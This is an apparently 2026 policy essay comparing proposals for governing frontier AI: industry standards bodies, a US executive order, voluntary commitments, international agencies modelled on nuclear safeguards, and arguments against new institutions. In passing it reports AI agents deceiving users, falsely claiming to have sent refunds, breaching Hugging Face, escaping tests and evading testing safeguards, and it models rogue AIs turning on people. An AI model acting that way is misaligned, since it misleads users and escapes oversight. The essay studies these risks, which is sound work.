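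The slowdown is the part of the plan that most needs a public supervisor, because American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to hold back their products. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic privately agreed to delay their next models by three months, they could end up in court. They could more easily defend a delay that Congress had authorised and a federal agency had approved.

The industry liked the proposal. Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed it, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who often disagree, both called it thoughtful. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser and usually an opponent of technology regulation, thought it better than direct government control. Kahn also cites a Bloomberg report that the White House was considering such a body under the SEC. The industry's support is some evidence that companies accept rules more readily when they help write them, but companies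 may also have liked the plan because they expected the rules to be mild. The analyst Carmi Levy dismissed it as a "self-serving roadmap".

### The June order and its unpublished rulebook

The government had already set up a weaker arrangement. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Ropes & Gray, highlights the choice of an intelligence agency over a civilian one.

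A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners", whereas Hassabis counts back from the model's release. The developer and the government choose the partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences. An earlier draft of the order would have given the government 90 days, according to an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR Group, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed order states that this part of it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

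The process measures only cyber capabilities, so GPT-6.1 Astra's repeated deception of users would not have brought it under the order. The Next Web's *Trump signs downsized AI executive order* notes that a developer can also decline to take part. But developers may not have felt free to decline. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department issued its unpublished order against Anthropic, which gave every other developer a good reason to stay on friendly terms with the government.

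The White House then did not publish the details of the scheme. Officials reviewed a draft with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies on 4 August. Fortune's *Baffling White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework it reviewed* (2026) reported that only companies that might take part would see it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported complaints from smaller laboratories. A company that hopes to build a frontier model in a year cannot prepare for rules it hasn't read.

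On 9 September the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published a coalition letter asking the president to release the framework. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, wants mandatory disclosure and access to the courts to accompany any attempt to restrict a model.

The test questions should stay secret, because a published test of hacking ability could give attackers ideas and developers could train their models to pass it. But the government could publish the deadlines, the selection of trusted partners and the procedure for appeals without helping any attacker.

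### Four layers of control and no penalty

The commitments that companies signed on 29 September go beyond cybersecurity. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of the text, which is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump signed it, as did Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Elon Musk for xAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. The signatories include five of the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's index, and the other four are Chinese or French.

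Each company promises four layers of control. First, it monitors its models during training and deployment, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and ensures that they do not break into computer systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. Fourth, an independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the other three layers.

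The auditor is required to assess only whether the controls "are operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. If OpenAI's controls tested only for biological weapons and hacking, an auditor could confirm that they worked while a model kept falsely telling customers that it had sent refund requests.

American listed companies check their accounts in much the same way, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and a committee of the board, but the law backs up each layer. Executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison, and an auditor can lose its registration. Outside auditors used to largely regulate themselves. Congress abandoned that approach in 2002, after the collapse of Enron, an energy company whose auditor had approved its accounts, and created a board under the SEC to inspect auditors.

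Duball reports that nobody announced a way to enforce the AI commitments. Trump called them "morally binding" and, according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026), "almost like a constitution". The document allows for later legislation, and Zuckerberg described it as a start. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the administration was considering whether to give the agreement legal force.

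On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before its agents breached Hugging Face. The second layer works only if executives listen to the people in it. A later section covers whether developers kept their earlier pledges.

Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, called the agreement "in many ways a positive step" but thought it left questions unanswered. The agreement is cheaper than a new agency, and companies could start on it at once. But a company can drop a voluntary standard at any time, and would be most tempted to when a rival was about to overtake it.

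This is presumably why the Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) concludes that the agreement needs either binding enforcement or federal oversight. Defenders of the agreement could answer that existing law already provides a little of both. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, which may include those that advertise safeguards they don't maintain. But when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, and left out the trade commission. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argues that only liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies can reduce the harm.

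### Who pays and who is trusted

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) describes a body like FINRA as a reasonable idea whose success would depend on its design. Its three writers include a former chief AI officer of the NSA and a former chief AI adviser at the government's standards institute.

They worry first about who funds the evaluator, and compare an industry-funded one to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid these agencies to rate the bundles of mortgages they wanted to sell, and could switch agencies if they disliked a rating. The agencies gave their highest rating to many bundles that later collapsed.

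This comparison fits the September agreement better than Hassabis's proposal. Under the agreement, a company arranges its own audit and could look for an undemanding auditor. An AI developer could not choose a more lenient Standards Body if there were only one, just as a broker cannot choose a more lenient alternative to FINRA. Industry money also does not always destroy trust. Drug companies' fees pay for a large part of the work of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the companies cannot withhold those fees when they dislike a decision.

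A single body could still become too close to its members. FINRA guards against this by giving public representatives more board seats than industry representatives, but the Council on Foreign Relations warns that the public members' interests may shift over time until their majority offers little protection. It would prefer to split the work, with neutral funders paying for writing the standards that define "safe" and "tested" and the companies paying for shared testing equipment. Neutral funding on that scale would be hard to find. Government is the obvious source, but relying on it would give the politicians who control the budget some power over the standards.

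Secrecy would be harder for an AI body than for FINRA, whose examinations of brokers don't produce national security secrets. A body with early access to every frontier model would be one of the world's most attractive targets for spies. If it kept everything classified, it might in effect become part of the intelligence services, but if it avoided dangerous subjects, a foreign government might be the first to discover what the models could do. Hassabis proposes that federal agencies and national laboratories work with the body on security-related tests. A public regulator would attract the same spies, so the risk of espionage is mainly an argument for strong security, whoever does the testing.

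The Council on Foreign Relations also doubts that governments in Brussels, London, Seoul or Tokyo would accept an American body funded by American companies as a judge of international standards. Ordinary people might not trust it either if it tested for bioweapons but ignored jobs and privacy. Kahn suggests that good work could win over foreign governments, since many of them rely heavily on the FDA's decisions about drugs. The FDA example is encouraging, but the FDA is a public agency and earned its reputation over many decades.

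### Where a pledge becomes an institution

People use "self-regulation" for arrangements that have little in common:

| | Can a company stay out? | Who checks? | What happens to a company that fails? |
|---|---|---|---|
| September commitments | Yes | Its own staff, an outside auditor and its board | No penalty announced |
| June executive order | Yes | The NSA and other agencies | No penalty in the order |
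| Hassabis's body, at first | Yes | The Standards Body | No penalty proposed |
| Hassabis's body, later | Only by staying out of the US market | The Standards Body | It cannot deploy the model in the United States |
| FINRA | Only by giving up trading for the public | FINRA, under the SEC | Fines, suspension or expulsion |

Pledges remain popular with AI developers. LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* on 4 December 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that had agreed to the ten Dumfries House Principles on responsible AI. The principles grew out of a meeting King Charles III had called in Scotland two months earlier.

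Anyone who thinks pledges like these are enough rejects premise 3, that only a body outside the developers can close the gap. Supporters of Hassabis's later stage accept most of that premise, because a single body that tests every frontier model and can keep models off the American market is an external institution, even if the developers pay for it and help write its rules. Nuclear operators also have an industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which works alongside a public regulator.

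Hassabis and Amodei therefore disagree less than the labels suggest, mainly over who would employ the testers and how soon the tests would become compulsory. Microsoft has moved towards the stricter side on timing. Nadella backed Hassabis's initially voluntary scheme in July, but by December Microsoft had called for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, in *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026). It wanted governments to build on standards the industry had developed but keep the final say over the requirements.

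Either kind of body could require a Chinese company to pass tests before offering a model to American customers, but as Kahn points out, neither could do anything about a model that a foreign government built for its own army.

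## The view that only an international agency would be enough

Supporters of an international agency think that national regulators and an American standards body would not be enough, because AI systems and the harm they cause cross borders. At a UN summit in Bridgetown in November 2026, Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, answered a question about an AI agent that hacks a Barbadian bank. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), she thought the developer should have to pay and her government should be able to cut off the developer's models in an emergency. Barbados could put both rules into law, but the developer's staff and computers would probably be in the United States or China, and a country of fewer than 300,000 people has few ways to make a foreign company comply.

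Larger countries have the same problem in a milder form. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, argued that foreign products and accidents could make national regulation ineffective even inside the country that adopts it. Suppose the United States required 90 days of testing and another country required none. A developer in the second country could release an untested model that harmed Americans, and American developers would press Congress for a shorter wait. Ho and colleagues also thought that governments might hesitate to regulate properly because AI brings geopolitical advantages.

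This is a better argument for coordination than for an agency. A large market can impose its rules on foreign companies, as the European Union does with its AI Act, but those rules don't affect a model that is never sold there. An agreement between the United States and China, where most frontier developers are, might also cover most of the danger for a while. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligent AI for two decades. They estimate that if the United States alone stopped development, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped, they think somebody else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

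### How much states would have to accept

Some lawyers think that states already have an obligation to act. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, derive it from the right to life and the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty does not justify delay when the harm could be irreversible. They concede that lawyers still dispute the principle's exact limits. Even if they are right, no inspectors check whether states meet the obligation, and no court could easily make the United States or China honour it.

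Ho and colleagues listed eight things that international institutions could do: support safety research, build expert consensus, develop frontier AI, spread access to it, set standards, help countries apply them, monitor compliance, and control inputs such as chips. A state gives up almost nothing by taking part in consensus-building, and the UN now has a scientific panel for it, which presented a preliminary report in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). A state gives up much more by accepting monitoring, because it has to let foreigners examine its companies' most valuable secrets. Ho and colleagues were unsure why a reluctant state would agree to that.

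Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, offers access to chips as the reason. He proposes four institutions, which he expects to take years or decades to build:

1. National regulators require developers to give notice of large training runs, then to submit safety cases for them, and perhaps eventually to get approval for a release.
2. An International AI Agency brings these national systems into line with one another and checks that they work. It also spreads the technology's benefits.
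3. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, only states whose regulation the agency has certified may import the most advanced chips.
4. The United States and its allies train frontier models together, in a partnership with companies.

The first step is close to what Amodei wants, so this kind of agency would supervise national regulators but could not replace them. The chip sanction would work well against Barbados, which makes no chips, but badly against the United States, whose companies design most of the best ones.

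Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* describes a different approach, the "IAEA for AI" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed in 2026. This US-led forum would certify countries, companies and safety standards, and reward compliance with access to frontier models and markets. The comparison is loose, because no single country leads the IAEA and it cannot cut anyone off from nuclear reactors. Altman's forum would be more like a club of suppliers, and a country with good models of its own would have little reason to obey it.

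Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. The coalition would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and would have to approve and monitor any run between 10²² and 10²⁴. The upper limit is a tenth of the amount at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit, so developers could hardly train a new frontier model lawfully. The coalition would also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable. It would respond to violations first with diplomacy and sanctions, and members could then escalate.

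The halt would not reduce the number of AI systems in use, because developers could keep running existing models. OpenAI, for example, could keep adding dots that use GPT-6 Astra. Scher and colleagues admit that once a model is dangerous just to run, an agreement has to control use as well as training, which requires more invasive measures. They also say that governments do not yet have the will for any of this, and suggest starting with transparency and building up.

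### Deterrence between states

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) was written by Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who was then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a voluntary moratorium would fail because armed forces want exactly the capabilities it would prohibit, and each side would suspect the other of secret work and continue its own.

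Hendrycks and colleagues expect fear of sabotage to restrain states instead. If an American project seemed about to produce superintelligence, China could not safely wait, because it would be in danger whether the Americans kept control of the system or lost it. Chinese agents could corrupt the training run or attack the data centre's power supply, and as a last resort China could bomb the building. The United States could do the same to a Chinese project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear standoff known as mutual assured destruction, and believe it already exists without any signed agreement.

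Deterrence has the advantage of not depending on trust, and a giant data centre is hard to hide or protect. But a rival would have to guess when an AI project had become threatening enough to sabotage, which is harder than recognising a nuclear attack, and a wrong guess could start a war. Hendrycks and colleagues propose reducing this danger by having states spell out how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and accept inspections. AI systems might do the inspecting, examining a rival's code and reporting only whether it breaks the rules. So verification would make deterrence work better too, even though deterrence can begin without a treaty.

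Deterrence also does very little for the Barbadian bank. No state is likely to sabotage a foreign data centre because an agent hacked a bank or lied to a customer, although such failures may become more common as the number of agents grows.

### Why the Baruch Plan failed

The first proposal for controlling nuclear technology was about as ambitious as the halt on superintelligence. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal advised the US government that inspections alone could not stop states from building atomic bombs, because the same mines and plants can serve both power stations and weapons. It recommended an international Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage the dangerous mines and plants in every country. An inspector who found a uranium enrichment plant run by a national government would not have to determine its purpose, because the plant itself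 would be a violation.

Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a version of this plan to the UN in June. He added a condition that no member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would keep its bombs until the control system was working. The Soviet Union wanted states to prohibit and destroy atomic weapons first, and it refused to give up its veto.

Each side had reason to reject the other's plan. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviets to give up their bomb project and let inspectors in while only the Americans had the weapon, and the Soviet plan would have required the Americans to give up that advantage in return for a promise. The UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none in December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect over Soviet opposition. The Soviet Union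 tested a bomb in August 1949.

A halt to AI development could fail for the same reason. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead as one of its drawbacks, while China might think an agreement to halt would freeze it in second place.

### How the IAEA and the treaty came about

The agency that emerged was much weaker, and it began as a way to spread nuclear technology. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers contribute nuclear material to an international body for peaceful use. The IAEA was founded in 1957 to promote nuclear energy and to check that nobody used its help to make weapons. At first it inspected only the plants and material that states placed under its supervision, often because a supplier insisted.

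The prospect of many more countries with nuclear weapons led to a broader agreement. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, recognised five: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Every other member promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the IAEA check all its nuclear material. In return, members could have access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The superpowers, which had failed to agree on Baruch's plan, wrote much of this treaty together because it restricted other countries more than it restricted them.

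Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than Kennedy feared, though military alliances and the cost of a bomb are part of the reason. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

The treaty is an awkward model for AI because it does not require the five recognised nuclear powers to open their weapons programmes to inspectors. An exact copy for AI would exempt the United States and China from inspection. The treaty also came nearly 24 years after Baruch's speech. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, note that AI may advance while diplomats are still negotiating, and that private companies lead its development, whereas governments led that of nuclear weapons.

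### How inspectors count plutonium

Safeguards work rather like an audit of a warehouse. Inspectors compare the operator's records with their own measurements and calculate the *material unaccounted for* (MUF) since the last stocktaking:

MUF = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

Suppose a small plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel starts the year with 50 kg. It extracts 200 kg and ships 190 kg, so it should have 60 kg left. The inspectors measure 57 kg, which leaves 3 kg of material unaccounted for (MUF).

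To judge whether that matters, they compare it with the *significant quantity*, roughly the amount a state might need to make one bomb. The IAEA sets this at 8 kg for plutonium. The missing 3 kg is less than that and may not be missing at all, since nobody can measure plutonium in tanks and pipes exactly. The IAEA expects a typical error (one standard deviation) of about 1% of throughput at such plants, which is 2 kg here. A loss of 8 kg would be four times the typical error and would almost certainly show up.

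The method works less well at bigger plants. Japan designed its plant at Rokkasho to extract about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, so an error of 1% would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Someone could take enough for a bomb without the accounts looking odd. The IAEA therefore adds cameras, seals, frequent stocktakings and inspectors who are always on site at large plants. It aims to detect the loss of separated plutonium within about a month, because a state could quickly turn it into a weapon.

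### What the inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq was an early member of the NPT. During the 1980s inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear research centre, at Tuwaitha near Baghdad, and found the declared material in place. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they discovered a secret weapons programme that had employed thousands of people and tried several ways of enriching uranium. Some of the work had gone on at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings the inspectors did not visit. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots as inspectors photographed lorries loaded with enrichment equipment.

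The inspectors had mostly done what the rules required. They were checking whether declared material was missing, while Iraq was mainly using material and equipment it had never declared.

In 1997, the IAEA's board approved a remedy called the Additional Protocol. A state that accepts it must also report its uranium mines, its production of centrifuge parts, and some research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places, usually at 24 hours' notice, and can wipe surfaces for tiny particles that reveal past enrichment. More than 140 states have a protocol in force. The protocol is voluntary, however, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

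Detecting a violation does not guarantee that anyone will stop it. In 1992 the IAEA analysed samples from North Korea and concluded that the country had probably extracted plutonium more often than it admitted. North Korea refused to open two suspect sites and tested a bomb in 2006. The IAEA can report a violator to the Security Council, but the permanent members still have the veto that Baruch wanted to remove.

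### What an AI agency could count

| | Can inspectors count it? | Can someone copy it? | Can a state hide it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | Yes, within a margin of error | No | Small amounts, yes |
| AI chips | Yes, but a count does not show what they are doing | Only with an extremely advanced factory | Small clusters, yes; large ones need conspicuous amounts of power |
| Model weights | Not reliably | Yes, perfectly and almost for free | Yes, on a portable drive |
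| Algorithms | No | Yes, by explaining them | Yes, in a researcher's head |

Chips are the best candidate, and in one respect easier to control than nuclear goods. Belfield reports that each type of sensitive equipment covered by the main nuclear export agreement has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in AI chip production have only one to three. An agency could give every advanced chip an identity number, record each sale, and check at random that chips are where their owners claim.

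A registry would miss any chips that a state never declared, just as nuclear safeguards missed Iraq's undeclared program. Scher and colleagues therefore insist on finding the chips that already exist. They would have intelligence agencies and police combine sales records, electricity use, tips from whistleblowers and surprise inspections.

It is harder to tell what a chip is doing. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements. Under a 1987 treaty, for example, inspectors could measure the neutrons from a Soviet missile's warheads to tell whether it was a banned missile or a permitted one that looked the same outside. There is no comparable instrument for detecting a dangerous AI system before it does harm, though there may be one for detecting a secret training run. Belfield describes a scheme in which an auditor sends puzzles to chips at random, and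 a late answer may mean that the chip is busy with an unreported run. The auditor learns nothing else about the work. Scher and colleagues think that such remote methods are at an early stage, so inspectors would at first need continuing physical access.

The nearest equivalent to the 8 kg of plutonium is the largest group of chips that an owner may keep outside a monitored building. Scher and colleagues set this at 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about two years to reach the prohibited 10²⁴ FLOP, so a hidden cluster of that size would pose little threat. But they also cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. After two years, the same 16 chips could train a model of the same ability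 in under three months. The limit for chips would therefore have to keep falling until it reached household computers, whereas the significant quantity of plutonium can stay at 8 kg for decades.

Scher and colleagues want to restrict research mainly for this reason. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, few enough for governments to interview. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and it would also be the hardest part of the agreement to verify. A single good idea can be worth years of steady progress. By one estimate they cite, the transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

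Model weights are harder to track than nuclear material because they can be copied. A trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. If a spy copied them, the developer would still have the original, so the kind of accounting that detects missing nuclear material would not reveal the theft. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, no agency can recall every copy.

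The number of chips limits how many copies can run at once, so a good chip registry would give a rough ceiling on the number of instances in each country, but it would not show whether those instances were behaving well.

### Where diplomacy stands

In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and raised the possibility of an international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), the text of their appeal, cited AI systems that had got around the safeguards used in testing. The next day, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" for controlling AI (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI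 safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026).

Amodei suggested to the Security Council that week that countries begin more modestly. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reported that he proposed narrow agreements every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways for states to verify one another's compliance.

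The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the full text. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to be able to shut models down, even during training and internal use. They will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them much discretion. Governments and companies also promise to share information about serious incidents, but they commit only to exploring whether a mechanism for cooperation would help. The signatories recognise that the law should make clear who is responsible when large-scale damage crosses borders, but they do not settle who would compensate the Barbadian bank.

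The number of signatories grew quickly. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, first counted six countries and ten companies. The Dutch text lists nine of each, and two weeks later President Macron claimed 18 national leaders and 11 AI leaders. The United States, China, Google and Meta were on neither of the first two lists, although the US Treasury secretary took part in the discussions. The declaration contains no shared limits on risk, and Stanciuc reported that the French safety group CeSIA complained it had no means of enforcement. It is only a pledge, but Macron has since argued that companies should have to accept its principles before they can enter a market.

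At the Bridgetown summit on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with credible, independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and help for countries that cannot test models themselves. The next day, Guterres told the Security Council that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because "we acted to hold their makers to account", as quoted in Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to do most of the work of persuading countries.

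China has been more open to a world body than the Trump administration. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it supported discussions at the UN about an international institution to govern AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly with its headquarters in Shanghai. But in the 2023 initiative China also objected to countries using technological monopolies and unilateral measures to disrupt the AI supply chain, an apparent reference to American limits on chip exports. Belfield's chip agreement would build on those limits. Without them, an agency would need another way to persuade Beijing and Washington to let inspectors into their data centres.

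## The view that no new institution is needed

An agency that needs both China and the United States to open their data centres may never exist, and some people think no new institution is needed. Few of them want to leave AI entirely alone, and they reach this conclusion in three ways. Some expect AI to spread slowly enough for existing agencies to keep up. Others expect many AI systems to keep one another in check, and fear a central authority more than they fear the systems. A third group would make developers pay for the harm they cause and let insurers price the risk.

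### A technology that spreads slowly

The best-known case for relying on existing institutions is *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything but took decades to do it. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) explains that the word does not mean mundane or predictable.

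"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes between inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people to use those products. Organisations change slowly, even when a new model appears overnight. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station opened, because owners first had to redesign the whole building to use it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

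The delay is longest where mistakes are dangerous. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it partly predicted what doctors already knew. Failures like this make hospitals cautious, and the Food and Drug Administration already supervises medical devices that contain AI. After automated trading apparently contributed to the "Flash Crash" of 2010, American regulators introduced new curbs on trading without needing a new agency.

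Narayanan and Kapoor want several regulators, each covering the use of AI in its own field. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability might be zero and that research could settle the question. They argue that a robot that stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly would be switched off well before anyone trusted it to run a factory. Their main defence is *resilience*, a society's capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. If an AI agent sent refund requests that its owner had not approved, the shop's fraud checks and the bank's limits would contain the damage, whatever had gone wrong inside the model.

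They also object that licensing would leave fewer developers, so more products would depend on the same model and one flaw would affect them all. In the 2000s, computer worms spread widely because so many machines ran Windows.

In May 2026 they answered the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson had praised their essay as one of the wisest he had read on AI, then asked "what if it's wrong?" He thought that AI's unpredictable new abilities might justify extraordinary rules. In their reply, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they describe three marks of an extraordinary measure:

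- it acts on harm that officials expect but nobody has demonstrated;
- it restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm;
- it bypasses the normal process of making law.

The more of these a measure has, the better its justification should be. The Commerce Department's unpublished order against Anthropic, a month later, seems to have had all three. A licensing law that Congress had debated and passed would avoid the third.

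### Harm that does not wait for adoption

Slow adoption offers little protection against a model that does harm before anyone adopts it. MacCarthy and Beier (2026) point out in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* that the incidents of summer 2026 happened during research and testing. Badly designed experiments led to cyberattacks on Hugging Face and on government websites in Australia and the United States. These incidents did not depend on any hospital or bank buying a model, and no sector's regulator was responsible for what happened inside the developers. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that human attackers do not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, and the same is true of an agent that escapes from a test.

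Adoption can also speed up sharply when a developer makes the change on its users' behalf. In August 2025, Sam Altman said that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and fewer than 7% of its paying users had been using its reasoning models on a given day. Days after the launch of GPT-5, which could choose a reasoning model for the user, those shares had reached 7% and 24%. Narayanan, quoted by the technology publisher O'Reilly, took the earlier figures as proof that use lags behind capability, but Altman gave them to show how fast use was rising. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique from 2026, argues more generally that a gradual start does not show that AI will go on behaving like earlier technologies. Its policy conclusions are still close to Narayanan and Kapoor's, because it treats slowing Western defences as the greater danger.

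The history in the original essay also gives only limited support to relying on existing institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that steamboat, meatpacking and aviation companies all once competed by neglecting safety, and that regulation ended these races. In each case the regulation came with new officials. Congress set up a federal steamboat inspection service in 1852, compulsory meat inspection in 1906 and an aviation regulator in 1926. Their best recent example is self-driving cars, where the careful company, Waymo, overtook its more aggressive rival, Cruise, partly, they say, because Cruise lost its licence. These cases support specialised regulators with real power, but they are less useful as a guide to governing a frontier model, which belongs to no particular sector.

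Supporters of resilience admit that it has a practical weakness, which is that legislators, agencies, hospitals and power companies must act together. Kapoor and Narayanan describe the US government's record on this as underwhelming, and warn that governments that do not invest in resilience may end up taking the extraordinary measures anyway. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe institutions as a source of stability but write that they also "need serious reforms", and they want evidence on whether AI could soon improve itself. They support considerable change but oppose a central gatekeeper.

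American politics may favour this view for now. After the midterm elections, Londono (2026) argued in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any AI law would have to survive the president's veto, which gave Congress a reason to prefer light regulation.

### Many systems as a check on one another

The second argument uses premise 1 to support the opposite conclusion. With more AI systems, there are more chances for one to go wrong, but also more systems that could stop it.

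*“Redundant” AI alignment*, a blog post, puts this into a small mathematical model. There are *n* AIs, each with a capability drawn at random from the same distribution and some chance of turning against people. If one does, the others try to shut it down, and they succeed if their combined strength, C, is greater than the rogue's capability:

C = a × (total capability of the M AIs that join in) ÷ Mᶜ

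The AIs choose the team, of size M, that maximizes C. The exponent c measures how hard it is for them to work together. When c is 0, they cooperate perfectly, and when it is 1 or more, a team does no better than its strongest member alone. The multiplier a is less than 1 if escaping is easier than catching.

Suppose a rogue AI with a capability of 10 faces five AIs with a capability of 4 each. None of the five could stop it alone. If they cooperate perfectly and neither side has an advantage, their combined strength is 20, twice the rogue's, and they stop it. If they cooperate less well, with c at 0.5, their strength falls to 8.9 and they fail. They also fail if they cooperate perfectly but the rogue has an advantage, with a at 0.37, the middle of the range that the post considers likely.

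The post then runs the model with a range of plausible values, including an average chance of 5% that any given AI turns. With 95% confidence, the chance of catastrophe is at most 15% for ten AIs and at most 1% for 200. For a single AI with nothing to restrain it, the upper bound would be 14.6%, which is the upper bound on the chance that it turns. By this measure, ten AIs are no safer than one, and the benefit appears only with many more.

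The result therefore depends on what counts as an AI. The model assumes that each AI's capability is independent of the others', which may be wrong, according to the post. Copies of one model are not independent guards, because a defect that makes one turn hostile may do the same to the others. If each frontier developer counts as one AI, *n* is about ten.

The benefit also fades as the AIs become less equal. If each improvement multiplies an AI's capability, small differences in luck grow into large gaps in capability. In the post's early scenario, the strongest of ten AIs is typically about five times as capable as the median one. In its later scenario, the strongest is typically more than a hundred times as capable, and the chance of catastrophe often stays above 10% even with 200 AIs. The early scenario is closer to the present, since the leading American developers are still within a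 few months of one another.

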